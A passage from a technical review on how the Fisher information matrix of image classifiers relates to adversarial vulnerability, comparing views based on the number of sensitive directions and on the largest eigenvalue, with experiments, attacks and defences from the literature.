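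An example with two features shows how far the mathematical argument holds. Let the class depend only on the first feature, with F_cat equal to 4 for that feature and 0 for the second, and let the layer's sensitivities to the two be a and b. The trace is then 4/a, which doesn't depend on b, so only the penalty favors reducing sensitivity to the second feature. Under the information bottleneck, the penalty is ½ ln a + ½ ln b, which falls toward minus infinity as b approaches 0. This expression approximates mutual information, which can't be negative, so the approximation must fail before b reaches 0. The general proof has a related gap. To check that F_code = βF_cat is a minimum, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use the inverse of F_cat, which doesn't exist when there are more than C − 1 features.

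The theory therefore supports the claim that surplus directions become weak more strongly than the claim that they become null. A perturbation along a weak direction still changes the activities a little, and a large enough one may change them a lot.

### The sensitive direction between two classes

With two classes, F_cat has the same form as the Fisher matrices of the earlier toy networks. Let p be the true probability of the first class and L = ln(p/(1−p)) its log odds. Then

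F_cat = p(1−p) ∇L(∇L)ᵀ

The only sensitive direction is ∇L, the gradient of the log-odds, with eigenvalue p(1−p)‖∇L‖². Because it is a gradient, it is perpendicular to the surfaces of constant odds, including the class boundary L = 0. All directions tangent to these surfaces are null.

When the surfaces are curved, the sensitive direction changes from point to point, and following it traces a curve that crosses the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal note that one such curve is enough for the whole task, because one can move any input along its own surface to the curve without changing its odds.

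The factor p(1−p) is largest on the boundary, where it is 0.25. If ‖∇L‖ is the same everywhere, as it is for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix, the eigenvalue also peaks there. If one class is more spread out, the peak moves toward it. One of the paper's examples has two equally common one-dimensional Gaussian classes centred at −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9. The boundary is at about −0.09 and the peak is at about 0.005, where the wider class has a probability of 0.60. The peak is usually this close to the boundary, but it can be far from it if one class is much wider than the other.

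For inputs well inside a class, p(1−p) is close to zero, so the network responds only weakly even along the sensitive direction. This may be why the traces that Grementieri and Fioresi tracked fell rapidly toward the end of training.

### Experiments with Gaussian classes and handwritten digits

In their most direct test of whether the two matrices match, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used artificial data with three overlapping Gaussian classes in a plane. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units with smooth, S-shaped responses. The noise in each unit of the last hidden layer grew with that unit's activity, at a strength of σ = 0.3. They knew F_cat exactly because they had chosen the class distributions. The noise was independent across units, so they could also compute F_code exactly by summing the units' contributions.

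They mapped F_code across the plane before training and after 10 and 100 passes through the training data. By the end, its largest eigenvalue was highest along the boundaries between classes, and the corresponding eigenvector crossed them at right angles, as in F_cat. The second eigenvalue kept shrinking relative to the first, except where all three classes overlap.

The rank bound can't explain this, because three classes allow two sensitive directions and the plane has only two. The second direction weakened because over most of the plane only two classes are at all likely, and distinguishing two classes takes only one direction. The result therefore supports a more specific claim than the rank bound, that the matrices match point by point. The evidence is only qualitative, however, because Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal present the eigenvalues as colour maps, rescaled at each stage of training.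 A falling ratio could also mean either that the second eigenvalue shrank or that the first one grew.

F_cat can't be computed for comparison on real images because their true class probabilities are unknown. The MNIST experiment used the network described earlier, with ReLU units and noise of strength 0.1 in the second of its two hidden layers. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and interpolated between the compressed versions of a 4 and a 9 to produce a path of 31 plausible digits. After training, the hidden layer's sensitivity along the path, averaged over ten runs, was greatest near the point where the network's classification changes from 4 to 9. The responses of individual units also tended to be steepest there. A path from a 1 to a 7 gave the same pattern, as did a network with four hidden layers.

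Their earlier *Categorical Perception* (2020) had found similar peaks in a wider range of cases, including convolutional networks and pictures of cats and dogs. It used the cosine distance between the activities for neighbouring images as a proxy for Fisher information. On the path from 4 to 9, the proxy and the exact value were almost identical apart from scale.

The digit experiments give one number per image, the sensitivity along a path, so they show where the hidden layer is sensitive but not in how many of the 784 directions. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal ran no adversarial attacks, so their results don't connect the loss of sensitive directions to robustness.

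### How rank changes with depth in other networks

Other researchers have counted the sensitive directions in much larger networks, but did not compare them with F_cat. They found that networks lose some of these directions even without training. The chain rule multiplies the layers' Jacobians together, so each further layer can only preserve the rank of the product or lower it.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, prove this and test it on six networks already trained on ImageNet, among them two convolutional ResNets and two transformers. Computing the full Jacobian of ResNet-50 for a single image would have taken several days and more than 150 gigabytes of memory, so they took derivatives only with respect to the 768 values in a central patch of 16 × 16 pixels. They then counted the singular values too large to be rounding error. Singular values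 measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and their squares are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. The count fell with depth in all three families of network.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of directions in the last hidden layer that preserves 95% of a network's accuracy. ResNet-50 needed 131 of its 2,048, far fewer than the 999 that could affect the output of a 1,000-class model. The transformer Swin-T needed 344 of 768. These figures reflect how activations vary across images, so they aren't ranks of a Fisher matrix at any single image.

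In a third experiment, Feng and colleagues built untrained networks with random weights, each with 50 fully connected layers of 1,000 units. The rank of the Jacobian fell exponentially with depth under all three methods of choosing the weights. A low rank in a deep trained network is therefore not, on its own, evidence that training removed sensitive directions.

How fast an untrained network loses directions depends on its design. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, measured the effective rank of Jacobians before training, using a formula based on the entropy of the singular values. Effective rank equals the number of singular values when all are the same size and approaches one when a single value dominates. In networks 256 units wide, it collapsed with depth when there were no skip connections. Each skip connection restored some of the effective rank by carrying earlier activities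 around the layers that had lost it. The placement of normalization, which rescales activities, also mattered. Effective rank levelled off when normalization came at the start of each block, inside the branch that the skip connection bypasses, but collapsed when normalization came after the skip connection had rejoined the branch.

Everett then trained such networks on CIFAR-10. Those that began with an effective rank of only 1–2% of their width, about three to five directions, ended up with accuracy close to chance. Having few sensitive directions before training is thus associated with a failure to learn, whereas in Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory, having few after training results from learning well.

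Telling the two apart requires measurements of one network as it trains, and these are scarce for image classifiers. *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) tracked the first four singular values of a ResNet-18 as it learned to classify pictures of fruit, and found that they moved apart. That is consistent with a few directions coming to dominate, but four values provide little evidence about the thousands of others. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Oymak and colleagues that trained networks often have a few large singular values.

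The clearest figures from before and after training come from language models. These models predict the next token (a word or part of one) from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the number of classes hardly limits their rank. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes effective rank from squared singular values. For a layer with equal, independent noise on every unit, this is the effective rank of the representation Fisher matrix. In the trained Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all the layers together, out of 4,096 directions.

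The same paper measured OLMo, another language model, at several points in its training. Across all layers, the effective rank fell about eightfold, from about 326 before training to about 42 after 1.41 million steps. The paper concludes that the collapse is not caused by the architecture and describes it as a fall of two orders of magnitude. That description fits only if the final 42, which covers all layers, is compared with the untrained value for the last layer alone, about 4,006.

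## The view that few sensitive directions protect a network

If nearly every small change to a network's input barely affects its output, the network should be hard to disturb. This is largely true for random noise and other changes that nobody has chosen, and the Fisher matrix gives the size of the effect.

### Random noise and worst-case steps

Take a step of length ε in a random direction, in an input space of d dimensions. The eigenvectors of F are at right angles to one another, so the step's squared length is the sum of its squared components along them, and each of these averages ε²/d. Weighting each component by half its eigenvalue gives an average KL divergence of

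½ε² tr(F)/d

The worst step of the same length lies along the most sensitive direction and gives ½ε²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. The trace is the sum of the non-zero eigenvalues, none larger than λ, so it is at most λ times the rank. On average, a random step therefore has at most rank/d times the effect of the worst step. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this bound is 9/3,072, or about 0.3%.

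The KL divergence grows with the square of a step's length, so a random step must be at least 18 times as long as a worst-case step to have the same average effect. If all 3,072 eigenvalues were equal, random and worst-case steps of the same length would have the same effect, so the gap exists because few directions are sensitive.

A perturbation can change a network's output probabilities without changing the predicted class. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studied how large a perturbation must be to change the class. For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that random noise must be larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the input dimension. The 2016 paper added "semi-random" noise, in which the attacker picks the best perturbation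 within a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace. This is random noise when m = 1 and an ordinary attack when m = d.

For a linear classifier, the boundary between two classes is at a distance |f|/‖z‖ from the input, where f is the difference between the two classes' scores at the input and z is the difference between their weight vectors. An attacker restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space can use only the part of z that lies in the subspace, which on average has a fraction m/d of z's squared length. The shortest fooling perturbation is therefore longer by a factor of about √(d/m). For random noise, where m = 1, the factor is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extends the comparison to other kinds of random noise and reports that deep image classifiers follow the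 predictions.

Real networks have curved boundaries, and the theorem applies to them only if the curvature is small. For random noise on CIFAR-10, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times its distance from the image. Fawzi and colleagues didn't measure the curvature directly, and two-dimensional slices of the boundary satisfied the condition only for subspaces of about d/1,000 dimensions or more.

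Their experiments are better evidence. They tested four convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each network. The subspaces ranged from the whole input space down to 1% of its dimensions. In every case, the average length of the shortest perturbation that fooled the network was within 10% of the prediction.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the successful attack. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of images, and at least one random perturbation changed the answer on only 2.5% of those. For VGG19, the figures were 97.07% and 1.4%.

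The same experiment on CIFAR-10 gave less reassuring results. Here the networks distinguished only two classes at a time. Random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack fooled them on 0.17% of the vulnerable test images, but perturbations up to ten times as long did so on 40.57%. These are medians over the pairs of classes. Sutton and his co-authors prove that if the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, noise from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most

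½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

With δ = 10ε and d = 3,072, this is about one in ten million, so 2,000 attempts should succeed on at most about 0.02% of images. Either the boundary bends toward the image or the attack missed a nearer part of the boundary. In both cases, the protection against noise of this size is weaker than the flat-boundary model predicts.

### An attacker who chooses the direction

Having few sensitive directions does not protect a network against an attacker who can compute its gradient. One such direction is enough if the model's output changes sharply enough along it, as it did in the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked.

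Having fewer sensitive directions can help the attacker. Suppose the eigenvalues of F add up to 9. Nine directions could each have an eigenvalue of 1, or one direction could have an eigenvalue of 9. Random noise has the same average effect in both cases because the trace is the same, but in the second case an attacker needs a step only a third as long to change the output as much. Lowering the rank reduces the average effect of noise only if the trace falls, and it reduces the worst case only if the largest eigenvalue falls.

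The semi-random results show that an attacker doesn't need a free choice of direction either. In a random subspace with 1% of the input dimensions, the shortest fooling perturbation is only ten times as long as the worst-case one. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues found an average perturbation length of 0.48, which changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0012 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation ten times as long changes it by 0.012, or about three of the 255 brightness steps, which a person could easily miss. Purely random noise would need to change a typical pixel value by 0.48, enough to ruin the picture.

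Random testing is therefore a poor way to find out whether a network is vulnerable, and random noise is a poor defence. When Sutton and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images during training, even large amounts of noise barely reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack, and accuracy fell substantially.

An attacker can have many different small perturbations to choose from. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 images and looked for the shortest perturbation of each that changed the network's answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. In a linear ten-class model, ignoring the limits on pixel values, this search would run out after nine directions. In an ordinarily trained ResNet it kept finding short perturbations, and they became noticeable to the eye only after about the fiftieth.

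This is consistent with the rank bound, which applies to infinitesimal steps. The perturbations were long enough to reach places where the network responds to other directions, so an attacker can use more than the nine directions at the original image. Fifty out of 3,072 directions is only 1.6%, so random noise would still lie mostly outside them.

### Directions in which the data never vary

A more promising argument is about where the sensitive directions point. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. In CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance, and in MNIST, 86 of 784 do.

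Moving an image in a direction in which no image varies doesn't make it more like a member of another class, so a good classifier doesn't need to respond to the change. Srinivas and Bordt (2023) show in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that Bayes-optimal models, which make the best predictions the data allow, are more robust to perturbations that leave the data manifold (the surface on or near which the data lie) than to ones that stay on it. They found the same pattern in networks trained to be robust by several methods, including adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images.

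Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this insensitivity, and Melamed and her co-authors prove why in a simple case. Their network has d inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLU units and a single output whose sign gives the class:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

The output weights uᵢ stay fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. Training changes only the hidden weights wᵢ, which start as Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d in each coordinate. All the training inputs lie in a subspace P, whose orthogonal complement has dimension ℓ.

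When a training input x activates unit i, gradient descent changes wᵢ by a multiple of x. Since every x lies in the subspace P, every change to wᵢ does too, and the component of wᵢ orthogonal to P keeps its random starting value. The loss doesn't penalise this component because it has no effect on the network's response to training inputs, but it does affect the response to an input that an attacker moves outside P.

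The size of that effect follows by adding up the leftovers. At an input that activates k of the m units, the gradient's component outside P is the sum of k random vectors. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), its length is at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

If half the units are active and 90% of the directions lie outside P, this is 0.47. It doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows, whereas the length of a typical input grows as √d. The step needed to change the answer can therefore become very small relative to the input.

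A large gradient doesn't prove that such a step exists, because the gradient may change before the step is long enough to flip the answer. A second theorem constructs a perturbation outside P that flips the answer, and its direction is the same for every input in P, apart from its sign. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)ln(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units when there are 784 inputs. The gradient result doesn't have this requirement, which Melamed and colleagues regard as a limitation of their proof technique.

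They suggest two remedies that shrink the leftovers. One is to start from smaller random weights. If the starting standard deviation is 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the gradient outside P is at most 1/√d with high probability, so its size is no longer a reason to expect that a step much shorter than the input could flip the answer. The other is to penalise large weights (L2 regularization), which multiplies the leftovers by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the step size and λ here is the strength of the penalty. With ηλ = 0.0001, 30,000 steps reduce them to a twentieth of their starting size.

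Melamed and her co-authors tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, using MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions and artificial data on a sphere. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights made the networks more robust to attacks outside the data subspace and to unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks inside the subspace.

These results support the view that insensitivity protects a network, but they provide little evidence about the effect of rank, because a two-class network like this one has a Fisher matrix of rank at most one with or without the remedies. The remedies leave the number of sensitive directions at an image unchanged, but they change the direction and length of the single sensitive vector, which ends up closer to the data subspace.

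Real data also have no sharp divide between directions in which they vary and directions in which they don't. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) prove a companion result for two-layer networks. They show that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input makes it easier to attack the network by moving inputs off the data, without harming accuracy on ordinary inputs. This gap isn't the whole explanation, because a later paper by Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, notes that removing the surplus dimensions with PCA doesn't make networks robust in practice. The paper attributes this to directions in which the data vary only a little.

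Their example is a classifier of birds and insects. Wing length varies widely but overlaps between the two groups, since some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less but separates the groups perfectly. In their linear models, the number of training steps needed to learn a direction grows with the inverse of its variance, so a feature with a tenth of the standard deviation takes about 100 times as many steps. If training stops early, the network relies too much on wing length and places its boundary too close to the data. The network is vulnerable because it is not sensitive enough to a low-variance direction, so low variance alone does not mean a network should ignore a direction.

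Haldar and his co-authors also report that very long ordinary training gave about 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, where such networks normally score near zero. The 60% figure is probably an overestimate, because they tested only with PGD, an attack that takes repeated steps along the loss gradient, and the training loss had been close to zero for most of the training. When the loss is that close to zero, PGD can lack a usable gradient even if there are perturbations that would fool the network.

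### Training a network to ignore more directions

If attacks depend on a few directions, a defender could find those directions and train the network to respond less to them. Johnson and Rim (2026) did this on MNIST in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. They used the pattern of active and inactive ReLU units to compute a small set of directions for each image. When they removed the components along these directions from adversarial perturbations, the attacks' success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the components in a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it only to 25.42%.

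They then penalised the network during training for responding along these directions. The resulting networks were as robust as networks trained on three-step PGD attacks for perturbations up to 2% of the image's length, but less robust beyond that. A typical MNIST image has a length of about 9, so this limit is roughly 0.18, less than a tenth of the average fooling perturbation of 2.11 that Zhao and colleagues found on the same dataset. The method's range is about as small as one would expect, since it relies on a description of the network near a single image.

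In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried the opposite approach of enlarging the set of changes that a network ignores. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and first multiplies each patch's pixel values by a matrix. If the result has fewer numbers than the patch, some changes to the pixels don't affect the result. One small model reduces patches of 3,072 values to 384 numbers, so 2,688 independent directions per patch are null. These directions are the same for every image and remain null for steps of any length, neither of which is guaranteed for the null directions of F.

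Having many null directions doesn't protect the small transformer. In both versions that Liu and colleagues list, at least half of all pixel directions are exactly null, yet a one-step gradient attack that changed each pixel value by only 1/255 reduced the small model's accuracy from 74.19% to 13.79%.

The later layers are nonlinear, so Liu and his co-authors looked for an *approximate* null space there. They added the same noise vector to the patch representations of every image and adjusted it by gradient descent until it hardly changed the outputs. Shuffling the vector's entries, which keeps its length but changes its direction, made it much more harmful. The network had therefore learned to tolerate large changes in particular directions.

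For fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network), they began each round with large random noise and adjusted it until the average squared change in the class probabilities fell below 0.03. They then trained the network for 40 steps to classify images correctly both with and without this noise. After 20 rounds, accuracy had improved on clean images and under every attack they tried:

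| Model | Clean images | One-step attack | Patch-Fool (alters small patches) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, before | 74.19% | 13.79% | 0.68% |
| Small, after | 77.47% | 25.95% | 19.10% |
| Base, before | 77.68% | 25.65% | 15.92% |
| Base, after | 81.42% | 36.50% | 23.52% |

The network also tolerated larger noise as fine-tuning went on, which Liu and his co-authors take as an informal sign that the approximate null space was growing. They didn't count its dimensions or compute a Fisher matrix, so the experiment doesn't show that the network had fewer sensitive directions afterwards. The one-step attack used a quarter of the usual ImageNet perturbation budget, and they didn't report results under AutoAttack.

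Two of the paper's own comparisons make the gains look less impressive. Fine-tuning the small model on PGD attacks raised its accuracy under the one-step attack to 39.37%, compared with 25.95% from null-space noise, but lowered its accuracy on clean images to 70.53%. When random Gaussian noise replaced the learned noise, accuracy under the same one-step attack still rose to 23.18%, so about three quarters of the improvement on that attack required no search for null directions.

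## The view that the largest eigenvalue, not the rank, decides vulnerability

An attacker needs only one direction that works, so several researchers judge a network by its most sensitive direction and ignore how many other sensitive directions it has. For perturbations of length at most ε, the largest possible KL divergence is about ½ε²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. An attacker reaches it by moving the input a distance ε along the first eigenvector. The rank does not affect this maximum, so a network with one nonzero eigenvalue of 4 has the same worst case as a network with nine such eigenvalues.

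Because ε is squared, cutting the largest eigenvalue to a quarter only doubles the step length ε an attacker needs for the same KL divergence.

### Finding the most sensitive direction

Nobody has to write down the full matrix F to find its top eigenvector. The small matrix that Zhang and colleagues use in its place already gives the largest eigenvalue. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, also recover the eigenvector from it. Put the gradients g_c side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and the class probabilities on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. Then F = QΛQᵀ, and the small matrix is P = Λ^½QᵀQΛ^½. If u is an eigenvector of P, so that Pu = λu, multiplying both sides by QΛ^½ gives

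F(QΛ^½u) = λ(QΛ^½u)

So v = QΛ^½u = Σ_c √p_c u_c g_c is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. For CIFAR-10, the calculation requires only ten gradients and a 10 × 10 matrix.

We can check the formula on the two-input toy network from the start of the report. With both classes at probability one half, the network's gradients are g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−2, −1), and P has rows (2.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5). The top eigenvector of P is (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 5. The formula then gives v = (2, 1), the sensitive direction found earlier.

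Zhao and colleagues use *power iteration* instead. They start from a random vector η and repeatedly replace it with Fη, rescaled to length one. Each multiplication stretches the component along every eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. Computing Fη needs only the gradients:

Fη = Σ_c p_c (g_c·η) g_c

On CIFAR-10, decomposing the full matrix took 1.49 seconds and power iteration took 0.28. On ImageNet, the full decomposition was infeasible and power iteration took 48 seconds. Zhao and his co-authors cut that to about 3 seconds by sampling classes according to their predicted probabilities, with about a fifth as many draws as there are classes. Decomposing P is faster than power iteration when there are few classes, but slower when there are many. In timing tests by Zhang and colleagues on random matrices, it took 0.0016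 seconds with ten classes, against 0.0136 for power iteration, and 30 seconds with 10,000 classes, against 1.4.

Trying many random directions and keeping the largest sensitivity fails in pixel space for the same reason that random noise rarely fools a network. With 10,000 input dimensions and ten classes, Zhang and colleagues found that the best of 1,000 random vectors fell 99.83% short of the largest eigenvalue, compared with 13.91% for the same search on the small matrix P.

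The shortcut is hard to avoid when the evaluator can see a network's outputs but not its gradients. For that case, Zhang and colleagues estimate slopes by comparing the outputs at points a small distance either side of the image, along random directions. For ResNet18 on chest X-rays, this gave 0.0056, compared with 5.95 from the gradients. On CIFAR-100, it gave 0.0032 instead of 0.73. These estimates are too low by factors of about 1,060 and 230, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as an order of magnitude too low. They still put the two datasets in the right order, but they are too far off to count as measurements of the worst direction.

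### The one-step spectral attack

Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea of judging vulnerability from the eigenvalues. Their *one-step spectral attack* computes the top eigenvector at an image, scales it to the chosen length and adds it to the image, with whichever sign raises the loss. They compared it with the fast gradient method, which steps along the gradient of the loss, by searching for the shortest perturbation of each kind that changed the network's answer.

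| Dataset | Network | Mean length, gradient | Mean length, spectral | Fooling rate, gradient | Fooling rate, spectral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small VGG | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The eigenvector's perturbations are shorter on all three datasets, but the margin shrinks from 15% on MNIST to under 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

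Zhao and his co-authors also plotted the size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network against the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, using 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Images with larger eigenvalues needed smaller perturbations, and the size fell roughly linearly with the logarithm.

This supports the view, though the straight line doesn't match the formula. If every image needed the same KL divergence before its label changed, the length of the perturbation would be proportional to 1/√λ₁, and a hundredfold rise in the eigenvalue would divide the length by ten. In the plot, the length falls linearly with the logarithm of the eigenvalue, so a hundredfold rise subtracts a fixed amount instead. The eigenvalue therefore helps to sort images by vulnerability, but ½ε²λ₁ can't be used to calculate how long the perturbation must be. The plot also compares images within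 only one network, so it doesn't show whether a network with smaller eigenvalues is more robust than another, which is what a defender wants to know.

The eigenvalue is useful for detecting attacks. It rises along the direction of the perturbation, so attacked images tend to have larger eigenvalues than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to detect attacked images from their 20 largest eigenvalues. Its AUC was between 0.93 and 0.99 on MNIST and between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. With ten classes, at most nine of those eigenvalues can be non-zero, so the other eleven could only have been rounding error. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Zhao and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner, who got past earlier detectors by changing what the attack optimised.

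### Why the eigenvector gains so little over the gradient

Zhao and colleagues prove a theorem meant to explain why their attack works. It uses J_p, the Jacobian of the class probabilities (not of the logits), so that F = J_pᵀ diag(1/p) J_p. They assume that J_pJ_pᵀ is invertible and conclude that the network does not "compress" a sufficiently small spectral perturbation, meaning that the output distribution moves a distance equal to the perturbation's length under F. The proof separates the null space from its orthogonal complement, which contains the top eigenvector because its eigenvalue is positive.

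As written, the assumption never holds for a softmax classifier. Probabilities sum to one, so the rows of J_p sum to zero, and multiplying J_pJ_pᵀ by the all-ones vector gives zero. For example, if two classes have probability gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), then J_pJ_pᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and no inverse. Dropping one class, whose probability is one minus the rest, can fix this because the remaining C − 1 rows can be independent. The conclusion about the null space holds whenever F is not zero, because in any symmetric matrix an eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is at right angles to every null direction.

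But a plain gradient attack avoids the null space too. A null direction is orthogonal to every g_c, and the gradient of the loss is −g_y, where y is the true class. The gradient therefore has no null component, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the eigenvector over the gradient.

With two classes the attacks are identical. F is p₁p₂(∇s)(∇s)ᵀ, where s is again the difference between the logits, so its top eigenvector lies along ∇s. If the first class is correct, the gradient of the loss is −p₂∇s, which lies along the same line. Zhang and colleagues derive nearly the same result for a network with many classes by keeping only two of them, the predicted class and either the true class or the nearest rival. A well-trained network probably puts almost all the probability on two classes for most images, so the small gains in the table are about what one should expect.

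With three classes, the loss gradient and the top eigenvector can be orthogonal. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.90 and two rivals have 0.05 each. The correct class's logit is constant, and the rivals' logits rise with slope one, one in x₁ and the other in x₂. The loss gradient points along (1, 1), and a small step in that direction makes both rivals more probable. The top eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of 0.05, compared with 0.045 for the gradient direction. A small step along the top eigenvector moves probability from one rival to the other and, to first order, leaves the correct class at 0.90.

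The shortest perturbation that changes the answer raises the logit of a single rival class, along (1, 0) or (0, 1), and has length ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. Along the gradient or the eigenvector, the required length is 4.09. So the direction that disturbs the probabilities most need not be the one that changes the top class with the smallest perturbation, even in a model whose logits are exactly linear. In a real network, the eigenvector also changes as the input moves, which a two-step attack can exploit.

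### Defences that shrink the eigenvalue

If the largest eigenvalue decides vulnerability, reducing it during training should produce a robust network. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix*, set out to do this. (Three of the authors had worked on the spectral attack.) They wanted to add a multiple of λ₁ to the training loss, but found it too awkward to compute, and made two substitutions. In place of F they took the Fisher matrix with respect to the output probabilities, diag(1/p), and in place of its largest eigenvalue they took its trace. The penalty became

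μ Σ_c 1/p_c

where μ sets its strength.

This expression does not contain the Jacobian, so it carries no information about how the network responds to pixels. Reducing the penalty can even increase the largest eigenvalue of F. In a two-class network, lowering the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.90 cuts the penalty's sum from 101 to 11, but the largest eigenvalue, p₁p₂‖∇s‖², rises ninefold if the logit gradients stay the same. Training could still shrink those gradients, but Shen and colleagues report no eigenvalues of F after training, so there is no way to tell.

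The penalty directly discourages confidence, since it is smallest when all classes are equally likely. Shen and colleagues compare it to *label smoothing*, which trains a ten-class network towards targets of about 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0.

Shen and colleagues' main result is on MNIST. With the penalty, the spectral attack fooled the network on fewer than 10% of images even with perturbations of length 6, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.8%. But three other one-step attacks fooled a network with nearly the same penalty more than 60% of the time at that length, so the spectral attack was missing perturbations that change the answer. Against nine attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, the penalty increased the average distance by between 24% and 73%, a modest improvement. On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs,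 they tested only the spectral attack.

*Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* (Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye, 2024) keeps the Jacobian. It measures distances between outputs with the Fisher metric and trains the network to be *partially isometric* around the training images. A partial isometry preserves distances for steps at right angles to the null space and ignores any part of a step that lies in the null space, so every sensitive direction gets the same eigenvalue. The derivation assumes a Jacobian of full rank, so the method controls the size of the nonzero eigenvalues but not their number. This makes it a fairer test of the view than the penalty on 1/p.

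Shi-Garrier and colleagues compared it with several other defences. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The MNIST budgets are 0.15 (apparently in the maximum norm) and 1.5 (Euclidean). The "Fisher penalty" is most likely the one from Shen and colleagues.

| Defence | MNIST, clean | AutoAttack, 0.15 | AutoAttack, 1.5 | CIFAR-10, clean | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
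| None | 99.01 | 35.70 | 10.38 | 92.93 | 2.49 | 0.47 |
| Partial isometry | 96.51 | 43.38 | 22.15 | 76.86 | 40.17 | 39.68 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.95 | 38.74 | 13.30 | 86.17 | 8.56 | 3.66 |
| Fisher penalty | 98.84 | 1.68 | 0.03 | 89.98 | 9.74 | 4.05 |
| Adversarial training | 98.98 | 73.34 | 95.43 | 80.78 | 68.82 | 66.61 |

Under AutoAttack, the Fisher penalty made the MNIST network much less robust than it was with no defence. Partial isometry helped in every column of attacks, which gives some support for controlling the eigenvalues, but adversarial training did far better in all of them. In their abstract, Shi-Garrier and colleagues claim better robustness than adversarial training for large perturbations, but these results don't show it.

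The CIFAR-10 results probably overstate the robustness of both leading defences. Doubling the PGD budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point for partial isometry and about two points for adversarial training, although an effective attack normally does considerably more damage with twice the budget. Shi-Garrier and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on MNIST.

*Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, 2021) describes a related defence that does not use the small-step approximation. It penalises the Fisher–Rao distance (the length of the shortest path, measured with the Fisher metric) between a network's output distributions for the clean and the attacked image. This controls the effect of one particular finite perturbation but does not directly limit an eigenvalue.

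### The eigenvalue as a score for whole networks

Zhang and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, to score robustness without running an attack. They average λ₁ over a set of images, and a lower score should mean a more robust network. As an alternative, they average 1/λ₁, for which a higher score should be better.

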